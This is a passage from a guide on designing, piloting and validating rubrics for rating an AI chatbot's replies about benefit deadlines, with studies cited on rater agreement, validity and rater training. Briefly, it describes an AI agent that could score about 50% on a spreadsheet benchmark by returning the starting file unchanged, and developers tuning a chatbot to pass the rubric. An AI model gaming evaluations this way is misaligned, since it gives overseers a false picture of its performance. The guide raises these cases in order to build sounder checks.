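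Unclear wording explains three of the disagreements. These replies contain the phrase "within eight weeks of losing your job", which only one of the two officers accepts as a date. Somebody has to decide what the question should mean before the team can reword it. The team shows the sentence to four people who have never claimed and asks them to work out the date. Two count from their last payday instead of their last day at work. The head of benefits therefore decides that the reply must give a calendar date whenever the citizen has said when she lost her job. The rubric now includes this rule, with examples of a passing and a failing reply.

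Some experimental evidence favours such specific rules. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) compared clear rules, incomplete rules and vague standards as instructions for labelling images. Of the annotators who had clear rules, 56% said that the instructions "helped a lot", compared with 40% for incomplete rules and 43% for vague standards. The study also concludes that clear rules improved performance, which these ratings alone would not show. Given the low figure for incomplete rules, an officer whose rubric covers only some kinds of deadline may be no better off than one who has only a general principle.

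Two more disagreements arose because the citizens did not say when they lost their jobs. One officer answered "cannot tell", while the other assumed that the job had just ended. Rewording would not supply the date. When the agency has a missing fact on file, it can add it to the rater's screen. Here nobody has the date, so the team changes the requirement. When the citizen gives no date, the reply now passes if it states the eight-week limit and the day the limit starts.

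Raters who lack information can easily appear to lack skill. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for rating what surgeons say to trainees during operations. Two raters with surgical knowledge practised on 30 remarks, discussed any scores that differed by two or more points on the five-point scale, and then rated 30 new remarks. Their weighted kappa was between 0.67 and 0.79 on five of the criteria, including clarity and encouragement, but only 0.44 on timeliness.

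The timeliness criterion concerns whether a remark came during or promptly after the trainee's action, but raters could not see when the trainee moved. The team had required every criterion to be scorable from a single transcribed line, without video or the surrounding dialogue, so no amount of discussion would have given raters that information. The paper instead suggests that timing is inherently hard to judge consistently. Chance may also explain part of the gap between timeliness and the other criteria, since with 30 remarks the confidence interval for timeliness ran from 0.24 to 0.58 and overlapped with theirs.

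The last of the agency's six disagreements is a real difference of view. The reply gives the correct date but adds, truthfully, that the office sometimes accepts late claims. One officer fails it because the citizen might delay, and the other passes it because the citizen deserves to know. Each can explain the other's reasoning, and they still disagree. If the team made them talk until one gave in, the rubric would reflect the more stubborn officer's view. The head of benefits can decide the question as policy. If she prefers not to, the agency keeps both answers and reports the pass rate under each.

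The team should look first for missing facts and then for unclear wording, because either can look like a difference of opinion. It should also choose the rubric's examples carefully. Kocielnik and colleagues also had a language model apply their rubric, and they added examples for the model from cases where both human raters had independently given the same score and the model had given a different one. They did not use cases where the raters had disagreed and then settled on a score through discussion. That seems wise, because a compromise score is a poor example of a point on the scale.

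### When rating changes the criteria

Reading replies also changes what people want from a reply. *Who Validates the Validators?* found two forms of this criteria drift among nine practitioners, who mostly graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. One of these two also twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

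Adding a criterion affects an evaluation very differently from relaxing one. If the chatbot often gives the month of a deadline without the day, officers may gradually start accepting the month alone. The pass rate would then rise even though the chatbot had not improved.

The practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests this is unlikely, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. It compares the situation to a court of law, where standards are never fully settled as new cases come in. This is plausible for developers who monitor a product for years, but an agency that has to decide by a certain date must finalize its criteria, even if it revises them for the next evaluation.

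Revising criteria after reading outputs does not always improve them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' help wrote criteria from a prompt alone, then revised them after reading three outputs. Some of the changes seem insightful. A dietitian who saw an output recommend the paleo diet added a criterion that ruled it out. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable language before reading the outputs, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

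Other changes look like mere reactions to the outputs. When one output opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian began requiring an immediate verdict. More generally, the criteria of experts and lay users became more alike after both groups had seen the outputs, often because the criteria described features the outputs already had. The paper compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model follows its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. It does not establish how much of the change was of this kind or test whether the revised criteria produced more reliable scores.

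It recommends that experts write criteria before they see any output and, if resources allow, return later to look for omissions. The agency has followed the first part by deriving its criteria from the claim that a citizen can apply in time. The team can then check each proposed change by first trying to justify it from that claim, without mentioning the reply that prompted it. Requiring replies to state the deadline is easy to justify this way, but requiring them to open with "You probably qualify" because one good reply did is not. The team then applies the new criterion to fresh replies, ideally from another version of the chatbot. If the criterion never changes a verdict there, it probably described a quirk of the first batch.

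Some of the change is learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified attempts at social influence and listed features such as their consequences, at the start and again at the end. Experts listed an average of 2.28 consequences the first time and 3.27 the second, while non-experts barely changed. The later answers were also more detailed overall. A longer list may not be more accurate, but raters who have been through several pilots probably know things that are not in the rubric. The agency's last round should therefore include an officer who has never seen the rubric. If she disagrees with the experienced officers, they should write down what they have learned.

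### Wording and order

The form of a question can affect answers even when nobody finds the question confusing. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) used five versions of the same labelling form to collect labels for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The version affected the models trained on the labels. Whether a tweet is offensive is partly a matter of opinion, and the paper notes that opinion questions are especially sensitive to wording and order.

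A team that can't choose between two wordings should therefore try both, with different raters for each, because anyone who has read the more detailed wording will remember it when using the other. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) describes a careful comparison of this kind, in which five labelling providers worked on the same images with a short text, a longer text, and a longer text with pictures. Each annotator used only one version. The providers received the least detailed version first and waited at least ten days before the next, and the researchers answered no individual questions about the instructions. The agency could give each wording to two officers and have all four rate the same 20 replies, though only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

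The order of items matters if raters become stricter, more lenient or more tired as they work. *Annotation Sensitivity* suggests that such effects may occur but does not test for them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators read examples of antithesis from research papers, such as sentences that begin with "Rather than", and marked the ones they found annoying. The items came in random order, and 80 of them appeared twice without warning. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80, and the other to 67, so they changed 24% and 16% of their labels on identical text.

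The second annotator also became harsher. For papers from 2026, the share marked as annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which the annotator labelled on a different day. The first annotator's rate was steady after the first fifth of the items.

Judging a deadline depends less on taste than judging whether a sentence is annoying, so officers' answers should be more stable. Random order helps because any change in strictness then affects all kinds of question about equally. The paper points out that this protects comparisons between groups of items better than absolute rates. The agency's decision depends on an absolute rate, the 90% pass mark, so the agency needs further precautions. It can begin each session with a few uncounted practice replies, and repeat some replies on different days to see whether verdicts change. It should also keep interim results from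 the officers. In the antithesis study, the annotators labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first, and the team had to check whether knowing the results had influenced them. It found no sign of this in one of its main comparisons.

### When to stop, and what to leave out

A team can always find another word to improve, so it should decide beforehand when to stop. Le and colleagues repeated their pilots until no more issues arose. This rule is sensible, but a team that looks less carefully for issues will meet it sooner.

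Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, set numerical thresholds for their pre-test. They collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 language models. Another model then listed the treatments in each answer and classified whether the answer recommended them or advised against them. People had to check these classifications. Before the instructions for this check were final, three coders tried them out in two rounds of ten difficult answers. The team measured the coders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They had decided to go ahead without revisions if alpha reached 0.80, and with revisions if it reached only 0.67.

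These thresholds applied only to whether an answer advised against a treatment. In the final test, human coders reached an alpha of 0.84 on that question but only 0.39 on whether an answer told the user to consult a professional, which sounds easier to judge. They agreed on the second question for 77% of the answers, but most answers contained this advice, so they would often have agreed by chance. A threshold for every criterion might have exposed the problem during the trial rounds.

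The agency therefore sets a threshold for each of its factual questions. It will stop pre-testing when a round on fresh replies meets every threshold and nobody proposes a change that would alter a verdict. If a question still misses its threshold after four rounds, the team will split it into simpler questions or drop it and record why.

In the second round, the officers disagree about the deadline for only 1 of 20 replies. That is encouraging, but with so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from almost zero to 25%. A pilot this small is useful for finding faults, but it provides little evidence that none remain. Its figures can still help the team estimate how many raters the main study needs.

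The final result must exclude the pilot ratings. The agency chose the pilot replies for their difficulty, so they do not represent what citizens ask. Officers rated them under earlier wordings of the rubric and have since discussed them. Most importantly, the team revised the rubric until it worked on those replies, so agreement on them would overstate how well it works on others. Le and colleagues and Wuttke and colleagues both excluded their pilot data.

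Flathers and colleagues applied the same principle within their main sample of 300 answers. Before coding began, they set aside 100 as a development set, to study errors and revise the coders' guide. Coders rated the other 200, the test set, under the final guide, and the team compared their ratings with the model's only once. If the team had revised the guide after seeing the result and tested it again on the same answers, the second result would partly have measured how well the guide fitted those particular answers.

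The agency's test set is the 300 sampled questions. The agency draws another 100 for the interviews and pilots, and nobody tries the rubric on replies to the 300 until the wording is final. It also sets aside a reserve sample of questions that the chatbot has not yet answered. If officers discover a serious fault in the rubric halfway through the main study, the team can finish under the old wording and report the fault, or correct the rubric and start again on the reserve.

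## Checking that the specification measures what it claims

In the second pilot round, the officers gave the same answer about the deadline for 19 of 20 replies, but they might have agreed as often on a question unrelated to claiming in time. Before the agency acts on a 90% pass rate, it needs reasons to believe that a citizen who follows a passing reply can claim in time. Validation means collecting those reasons and looking for evidence against them. The agency's figures are again invented.

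### The validity argument

Psychologists used to divide validity into three separate types, and a test maker could substitute one for another. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, objected that this view was fragmented and ignored what happens when people act on scores. He treated validity as a single overall judgement with six aspects. These are, roughly, whether the tasks cover the construct, whether people respond to the tasks as the designer assumes, whether the scoring matches the construct's structure, whether results hold for other tasks and groups, how scores relate to other measures, and what follows from using the scores.

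A list of six aspects doesn't tell a team where to start. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed a simpler procedure: state the claims that a particular use of the scores relies on, then evaluate those claims. They form a chain of inferences from the ratings to the decision. For the agency, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Claim | Evidence for it | What would break it |
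|---|---|---|---|
| From ratings to a score | The pass rate reflects how well the 300 replies meet the criteria | Officers give reasons that match the criteria; a recalculation by hand gives the same rate | Officers reward a confident tone; a spreadsheet error drops one criterion |
| From the score to unseen questions | The chatbot would do as well on the year's other questions | Random sampling, correct weights, a narrow uncertainty range | Staff picked the questions, or developers tuned the chatbot on them |
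| From performance to the construct | A citizen who follows a passing reply can claim in time | Advisers find nothing missing; people who receive passing replies claim in time more often | Citizens misread complete replies, or need something that no criterion covers |
| From the construct to the decision | At a 90% pass rate, the agency should open the chatbot to the public | The telephone service does no better; failures fall evenly across groups | Most failures affect people with only days left to claim |

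*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) divides a measurement argument into a claim, the data, a warrant that connects the two, and backing for the warrant. If the agency reports that 92% of replies passed, that figure is data. The claim that citizens could act on those replies needs the warrant that passing the rubric means a citizen can claim in time. Rating 3,000 replies instead of 300 would narrow the uncertainty range in the table's second row but would add nothing to the third row.

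Not everyone accepts that the last row is about validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" now covers both support for what a score means and support for what people do with it, and that these concerns are incompatible. The agency could measure the chatbot perfectly and still be wrong to open it, for example if spending the money on the telephone service would help more citizens. Whatever the agency calls the last step, it should keep the evidence for that step separate, because showing that a rubric is good doesn't justify the choice of threshold.

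### Expert review and raters' reasons

Experts can check whether the criteria cover the whole construct and nothing else. *Position* recommends that a team define the construct explicitly before developing the measurement instrument, because people outside the technical team can argue with a definition but find scoring procedures hard to engage with. Its main example is a measure of how much demeaning text about social groups a system produces, based on counts of certain patterns, such as comparisons with animals. Members of those groups might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a fault in the definition. An auditor might discover that a bug leaves one of the patterns out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument. A team that consults only one kind of expert will probably miss one of these faults.

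The agency asks two welfare advisers and three recent claimants to list what a claimant needs to know. They write their lists before seeing the rubric, because otherwise they would probably comment on its wording and overlook what it omits. One adviser writes that some claimants first need an identity number, which takes two weeks to arrive. Such a claimant could follow a reply that meets all the agency's criteria and still be too late. The team adds the identity number to the question about first steps and documents, and runs another small pilot.

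Experts' approval of a rubric is weaker evidence about its validity than an omission they find in it. A reviewer who says the rubric looks reasonable has established what *Position* calls face validity, which is inherently subjective.

Checking a specification also means examining how raters reach their verdicts. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence needed when people or models score exam answers that candidates write or speak in their own words. For human raters, the list includes think-aloud sessions with the rubric, records of how the organisers selected and trained raters, and checks on accuracy. For a language model, it also includes expert review of the reasons the model gives and studies of whether it gives the same score on different occasions.

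Casabianca and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, now an old model, on writing tasks from three tests, including the TOEFL test of English. For 123 TOEFL answers that two people had rated, GPT-4's scores correlated with the second person's ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the first person's ratings. GPT-4 seemed better than a human rater on agreement alone, but content experts who reviewed its reasons across the study found them accurate for only 65% of the responses they checked. The researchers warn that high agreement doesn't show that the scores agree for appropriate reasons.

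They also put the evidence in a table that showed what was missing. Nobody had repeated the scoring at another time, compared the scores with results from other parts of the tests, or studied the consequences of using them, and the sample was too small to compare groups of candidates. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to report GPT-4's scores alone. The agency can keep the same kind of table, including entries for evidence it has not collected.

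The agency checks its raters' reasons by asking officers to highlight the sentence that decided each answer for 30 replies. An officer who answers "yes" to the deadline question but highlights the date of a rule change has misread the reply, even if the right deadline appears elsewhere in it. People can invent reasons afterwards, so highlights are more useful for finding mistakes than for proving sound judgement.

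*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different measures of one capability should agree (convergent validity), and that the pattern of correlations should distinguish that capability from others (discriminant validity). To test convergent validity, the agency can compare officers' answers about the deadline with the results of a program that searches each reply for the correct date. To test discriminant validity, it can check whether clarity ratings depend on whether the news is good or bad. If people who have never claimed rate "you qualify" as much clearer than an equally plain "you do not qualify", the clarity question is partly measuring how welcome the answer is.

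The three factual criteria do not have to correlate with one another. A chatbot can state the income limit correctly and get the deadline wrong, and a citizen needs both to be right. Dropping the deadline question because it correlates poorly with the other two would leave the deadline untested, because the other two don't measure it.

### Outcomes and consequences

The most direct evidence for the third row of the table would come from what citizens do. Suppose the agency first limits the chatbot to staff, who check its replies before forwarding them, and then looks up whether the recipients claimed in time. Of 200 people who received passing replies, 170 claimed in time (85%), compared with 12 of 20 who received replies that officers later failed (60%). This supports the rubric, but urgent questions may be harder for the chatbot to answer and also more likely to end in a late claim. The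 agency should therefore compare passing and failing replies separately for urgent and non-urgent cases, although this leaves very few failing replies in each group.

When outcomes are unavailable, a team can test a prediction that it already has good reason to believe. *Position* notes, for example, that users often complain about demeaning text, so a measure of demeaning text should be related to complaints. At the agency, a chatbot supplied with last year's rules should score lower than one with the current rules.

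Using the scores also has consequences, some of which can make the scores worse measures. Once developers know that replies need a date, they might make the chatbot state one even when the citizen has not said when she lost her job. *Position* describes a different harm, in which a developer who uses a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text could end up censoring members of the groups concerned when they ask for help writing about their own lives. Opening the chatbot might also draw people away from the agency's telephone service, including those whose circumstances are too complicated for a written reply. The agency can check for this by comparing late claims in each group before and after the launch.

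### Tests with a known answer

Outcomes can take months to arrive, but a team can get evidence within days by making some replies worse on purpose and checking whether their scores fall. This planted-error test fits a definition of validity by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, which Truong and Koyejo set out. By that definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Correlation isn't enough, because long replies may tend to include the deadline, and raters who rewarded only length would then give scores that correlate with usefulness. Deleting only the deadline shows whether it affects the score.

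The agency takes 40 chatbot replies that state a deadline and makes a copy of each with the deadline deleted. Some officers rate both sets under an early rubric that covers only whether a reply states the rules accurately, and others use the revised rubric.

| Rubric | Originals passed | Altered copies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Revised | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

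The pass rate falls from 95% to 92.5% under the accuracy-only rubric, and from 92.5% to 10% under the revised rubric. The first drop is a single reply, which one officer's mistake could explain. One original passes the accuracy-only rubric but fails the revised one, and it should fail because the deadline in it is wrong.

The team then reads the four altered copies that passed. Two repeat the deadline in a closing list of steps, so the deletion was incomplete and the officers were right to pass them. In the other two, the officers overlooked the gap. All four came from originals that passed. Excluding the two incomplete deletions leaves 35 copies that should have changed from pass to fail, and 33 did (94%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 99%).

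Some precautions make the result easier to trust. No officer sees both versions of a reply, since comparing them would reveal the deletion. The team makes sure the altered copies read smoothly and mixes them with ordinary replies. It also prepares control copies by deleting an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If the control copies also fail more often, officers may be reacting to shorter or choppier text.

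The agency should choose which errors to plant by listing the ways a citizen could end up claiming too late, such as a wrong date or no mention of the identity number. If every planted error were a wrong income limit, the accuracy-only rubric would do very well in the test, because that is the kind of error it covers.

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran a planted-error test on every criterion that a model judge applied. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Fixed rules check 20 of its 129 criteria, and the model judge checks the other 109. For each of the 109, the team adapted a correct spreadsheet into a clean example and a faulty one whose violation of the criterion was unambiguous but not trivial to spot. The judge rated all 218 examples three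 times. It missed the planted fault in 11 of 327 verdicts on faulty examples (3.4%) and reported a fault in a clean example once.

The judge did worse on real work, missing 11.1% of the violations that experts found in 12 spreadsheets built by agents (about 25 of some 220, inferred from the published rates). One likely reason is that each planted fault sat in an otherwise correct spreadsheet, whereas agents make several mistakes at once and arrange their sheets in unexpected ways. The agency's officers will probably also overlook more than 6% of missing deadlines in ordinary replies, where they have other faults to notice.

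These tests show how well the judge applied the criteria, but not whether the criteria add up to a sensible score. Poeltl and colleagues note that an agent could return the starting file unchanged and generally score around 50%, because many of the criteria concern structure and format. Their stricter pass rate avoids this by requiring every calculated answer to be right. The agency can run a similar check by inserting the reply "Please see our website". This reply should fail on all the facts but may well get 5 out of 5 for clarity, which is a good reason not to average clarity with the rest.

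### Defects in the rubric

Planting an error requires someone to think of it first. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, look for a rubric's faults by applying it to several independent attempts at one task and comparing the verdicts. They distinguish four defects:

- Unfair: a criterion fails work that does what the task asked.
- Incomplete: attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion records the difference.
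- Non-discriminating: every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion.
- Non-checkable: the evidence available does not settle the verdict, so it may change when someone rates the same work again.

In one illustration, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, while another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both satisfy the rubric, but only the first will update when the sales figures change. Comparing the two attempts reveals this gap in the rubric, which otherwise looks complete.

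A criterion that gives every attempt the same verdict may still be worth keeping. If the agency's rubric forbade the chatbot to ask for a bank password, every reply would probably pass, but the agency would still want to know about the first one that failed. The attempts also need to vary in quality, because if they are all good or all bad, they will get the same verdicts and reveal little about the criterion.

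The method's results are promising but hard to interpret. RubricCraft rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the starting file alone. But the software that wrote the RubricCraft rubrics also had access to the differences between the starting file and the correct solution. The first drafts of these rubrics did about as well as the final versions, so comparing attempts cannot explain most of the gain.

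Attempts from three families of models prompted revisions that a single attempt had not. AI agents audited 19 such revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful ones accepted a mistake that all three models had made. The agents also found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. These counts need confirmation from people, but they suggest that when several systems contradict a reference judgement in the same way, somebody should recheck the reference before marking the systems down.

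Models applied the rubrics in both MBABench-2.0 and RubricCraft. The test designs also work with human raters, who can rate pairs of clean and faulty examples or fill in a grid of verdicts, but the models' error rates do not carry over to people. A model can rate one item three times without remembering it, but an officer may recall her first answer, so the agency needs different officers or a long gap between ratings. Officers may also look harder once they suspect that someone is planting errors.

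An experienced officer might fail a reply with no deadline even under the accuracy-only rubric, because she knows what happens to late claims. Her knowledge would make the rubric seem better than it is, and the fault would appear only when a newcomer followed it literally. The planted-error test, like the last pilot round, therefore needs an officer who has never seen the rubric.

### How often benchmark builders check

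Researchers who build AI benchmarks often skip much of this work. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted as evidence a mere suggestion by the designers that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

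The benchmarks gave even weaker support for generalising from the score to unseen items. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 12.3% took their items solely from data that was easy to get. Relying on such data can limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

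These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (mean kappa of 0.52). Only 13.0% of the benchmarks used any human ratings, so the review mostly describes automatic scoring.

Benchmarks that do rely on people can have the same problem. *Position* discusses StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so the online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding. Some might count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype, while others would not. The two reviewers of the benefits chatbot disagreed for the same reason.

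### How much validation is enough

An agency with a launch date may reasonably object that this work takes too long. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* acknowledges that validation on the scale some leading theorists demand would require "monumental effort", especially if it must cover unintended consequences. Casabianca and colleagues warn that the cost of expert reviews and other studies may cancel much of the saving from scoring with a ready-made model. Delay is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for an exam, because the developers may replace the version under test before the claims records arrive.

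The usual reply is that the effort spent on checking can depend on the stakes. Kane rejected the idea that every use of a test needs every kind of evidence. *Position* also holds that high-stakes uses need a higher standard of evidence, though it concedes that nobody can say definitively how much is enough. If staff always check the chatbot's replies, the agency might need only the advisers' review and the planted-error test, which took 160 ratings, or about 13 hours at five minutes each. If the agency opened the chatbot to the public, it would also need evidence about what citizens did with the replies.

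This reply is convincing, partly because much of the evidence concerns the rubric and stays valid when developers release a new version of the chatbot. The advisers' list of what claimants need, for example, still holds. The agency has to collect and rate the new version's replies, and plant a few errors in them in case that version phrases deadlines differently. A change in the law or an extension to another benefit is more serious, because a rubric that worked for one set of rules may miss what matters under another.

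The weakness of the reply is that somebody has to judge the stakes, and people who want to launch have a motive to judge them low. The stakes can also rise without a decision to launch, because if busy staff start forwarding the chatbot's replies unread, citizens depend on it as much as if it were public. So before any results arrive, the agency writes into its specification what evidence each option requires. If the pass rate is then high enough but nobody has yet matched replies to claims, the chatbot stays with the staff, and someone checks whether they are still reading the replies before sending them.

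## Choosing, training and calibrating raters

In the planted-error test, officers overlooked the missing deadline in 2 of the 35 replies that should have failed. Training might have prevented those mistakes, but it would not have helped the officers judge whether a first-time claimant can follow a reply, because they already know how to claim. Before training anyone, a team therefore has to decide who can judge each criterion. The agency's procedures and figures below are invented, as before.

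### Who can judge what

Checking facts usually requires expert raters. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. A model developer noted only that the answer lacked important detail, while a scientist from the field also spotted an error in the order of the tests. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that only 28% of studies of generated text used domain experts as raters.

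Experts miss errors too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, then watched ten other scientists judge answers about their own papers. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers, but the list of patterns appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. With only ten participants, it is hard to tell how much the list helped and how much came from simply looking again. Few raters will know a subject better than these scientists knew their own papers, so a list of the ways a reply can go wrong would probably help benefits officers too.

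The intended users of a system can judge whether they understand a reply, so the specification leaves the rating of clarity to people who have never claimed. But they can't check the facts, and may give top marks to a clear reply that gives the wrong deadline.

Some faults affect certain users more than others. A blind claimant may find that her screen reader garbles a list of documents laid out as a table, which neither an officer nor a sighted claimant would notice. One person can reveal such a problem but can't show how common it is. If the agency wants to report how clear the replies are to blind claimants, or to people who read the language poorly, it has to recruit enough raters from each group and present their ratings separately, because an average over all raters would almost completely hide a small group's difficulties.

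Crowd workers are people who do short paid tasks through an online platform. A team can recruit hundreds in a day. They can check a date in a reply against a rule summary on the same screen, but they can't tell whether the summary omits an exception. They may also be poor substitutes for claimants, because they probably find written instructions easier than many people who telephone the agency do. For this reason, the agency recruits half of its clarity raters through job centres.

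### Teaching a common standard

Before training its officers, the agency needs reference judgements, which are accepted verdicts on a set of replies. It picks 80 questions that are not among the 300 in its test set. Two senior officers separately rate the chatbot's replies and note the rule and the sentence that decided each verdict. They agree on 72 replies. The trainer uses the other eight only for discussion, because it would be unfair to fail someone over a reply on which the senior officers disagree.

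Calibration then takes six steps:

1. The trainer goes through the rubric with annotated replies. Each criterion has a clear pass, a clear fail and two replies near the border between them.
2. Each officer rates ten practice replies alone.
3. Each officer compares her answers with the reference judgements and reads the reasons for them.
4. The group discusses the replies on which anyone differed from the reference. If an officer shows that a reference judgement is wrong, the trainer corrects it.
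5. Each officer rates 20 fresh replies alone.
6. The trainer admits those who meet the standard. The others get more practice on the criteria they failed, then a new set of 20.

Personnel psychologists call this approach frame-of-reference training. They developed it for managers who rate employees, to give all raters the same idea of what good and poor work look like.

Practice matters because reading a rubric is often not enough. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists either to study a scoring chart on their own or to attend two 90-minute online training sessions. The trained group's scores for students' clinical skills were closer to the correct ones, right after training and at a later follow-up. *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the parts of such training separately,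 found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy even compared with a rigorously designed control group.

Officers should commit to an answer before they see the reference judgement. For *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 medical examiners who had compared their scores for a filmed performance with an expert panel's. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that those who knew the panel's score in advance gave the performance less thought. Some examiners also dismissed the panel's score when its reasons didn't convince them, so the trainer needs to give good reasons with each reference judgement.

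Research teams vary in how much of this they do. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of teaching in Hong Kong kindergartens. *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people rate language models' illustrated explanations of school problems. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) needed clinicians' ratings of depression and anxiety to test an automated system.

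| Study | Raters | Before the main ratings | During the main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues | 8 graduates or qualified early-years practitioners | Two days of training, then two rounds of five videos, each with individual feedback and a group discussion | Two randomly chosen raters for each of 77 videos |
| Bi and colleagues | 20 graduate students | A good and a bad example for each of seven criteria, discussion of borderline cases, then five trial items | All 20 raters for each of 30 explanations |
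| Vail and colleagues | Psychologists, social workers and doctoral students | Training to an intraclass correlation of at least 0.8 | Weekly calibration and quality checks |

The second round of videos in the classroom study let the trainer check whether the feedback had worked, since raters could not simply repeat what they had learned about the first five. The study reports weighted kappas from 0.672 to 0.861, but it describes them both as reliability among the raters and as agreement with a certified trainer, which are different measures.

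### How much training helps

Two meta-analyses in personnel psychology found that raters given frame-of-reference training were more accurate than untrained raters. The difference was 0.83 standard deviations in Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) and 0.50 in *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports both estimates. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The second is probably the better guide because it draws on over four times as many studies.

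Frame-of-reference training seems to work as intended. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that trained raters' ideas of good performance were closer to a reference than a control group's, and that raters whose ideas were closer also rated more accurately. Training that instead warns raters about common biases, such as leniency, has a weaker record. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that it can reduce these biases but still make ratings less accurate. For example, a rater warned about leniency may mark down good work.

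Roch and colleagues also found that one of the largest gains from training was in differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores follow the real differences between the people she rates. A rater can do well on this measure while scoring everybody a point too low. That wouldn't matter if the agency were comparing two chatbots, but its decision depends on whether 90% of replies pass.

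Evidence from medical schools is less encouraging. Thampy and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of training for examiners who watch students perform clinical tasks. Nearly all the studies used frame-of-reference methods. Some found modest gains in reliability or accuracy, and others found none. In a 2026 trial by Yeates and colleagues, which the review summarises, 171 assessors at 12 medical schools either received 35 minutes of training with two example videos or went straight to scoring. The training did not improve accuracy overall. It improved scoring of a borderline performance and brought outlying assessors closer to the rest, but these secondary results are more tentative.

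The agency should expect training to help its raters of AI outputs less than the meta-analyses suggest. Clinical examiners see a performance once and have to remember it, whereas an officer can reread a reply, so there is less for training to improve. According to the review, Watari and colleagues' training also did not improve raters who were already accurate, and an officer who answers a yes/no question about a date with the rules in front of her probably starts out fairly accurate. The agency should therefore spend most of the training on borderline replies, such as those that give the right time limit but count it from the wrong day.

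Training can also make raters stricter. Thampy and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Weitz and colleagues in which physicians attended a 90-minute workshop before scoring filmed examinations. They scored more harshly than untrained physicians, but no more accurately. In another study in the review, examiners with three days of training often marked down performances that the organisers had designed to be excellent.

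For the agency, stricter rating could decide whether the chatbot meets the 90% threshold. The head of benefits chose that figure because an earlier check had found complete answers in 90% of telephone calls. If untrained staff did that check, they may have passed calls that the newly trained officers would fail, and the chatbot would then face a harder test than the telephone service did. The officers should rate a sample of recorded calls under the same rubric, with the calls and the chatbot's replies mixed together and shown as plain text where possible. If only 84% of the calls pass, the head of benefits will know that her threshold came from a more lenient standard, and she can reconsider it before anyone counts the chatbot's passes.

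### Deciding who may start

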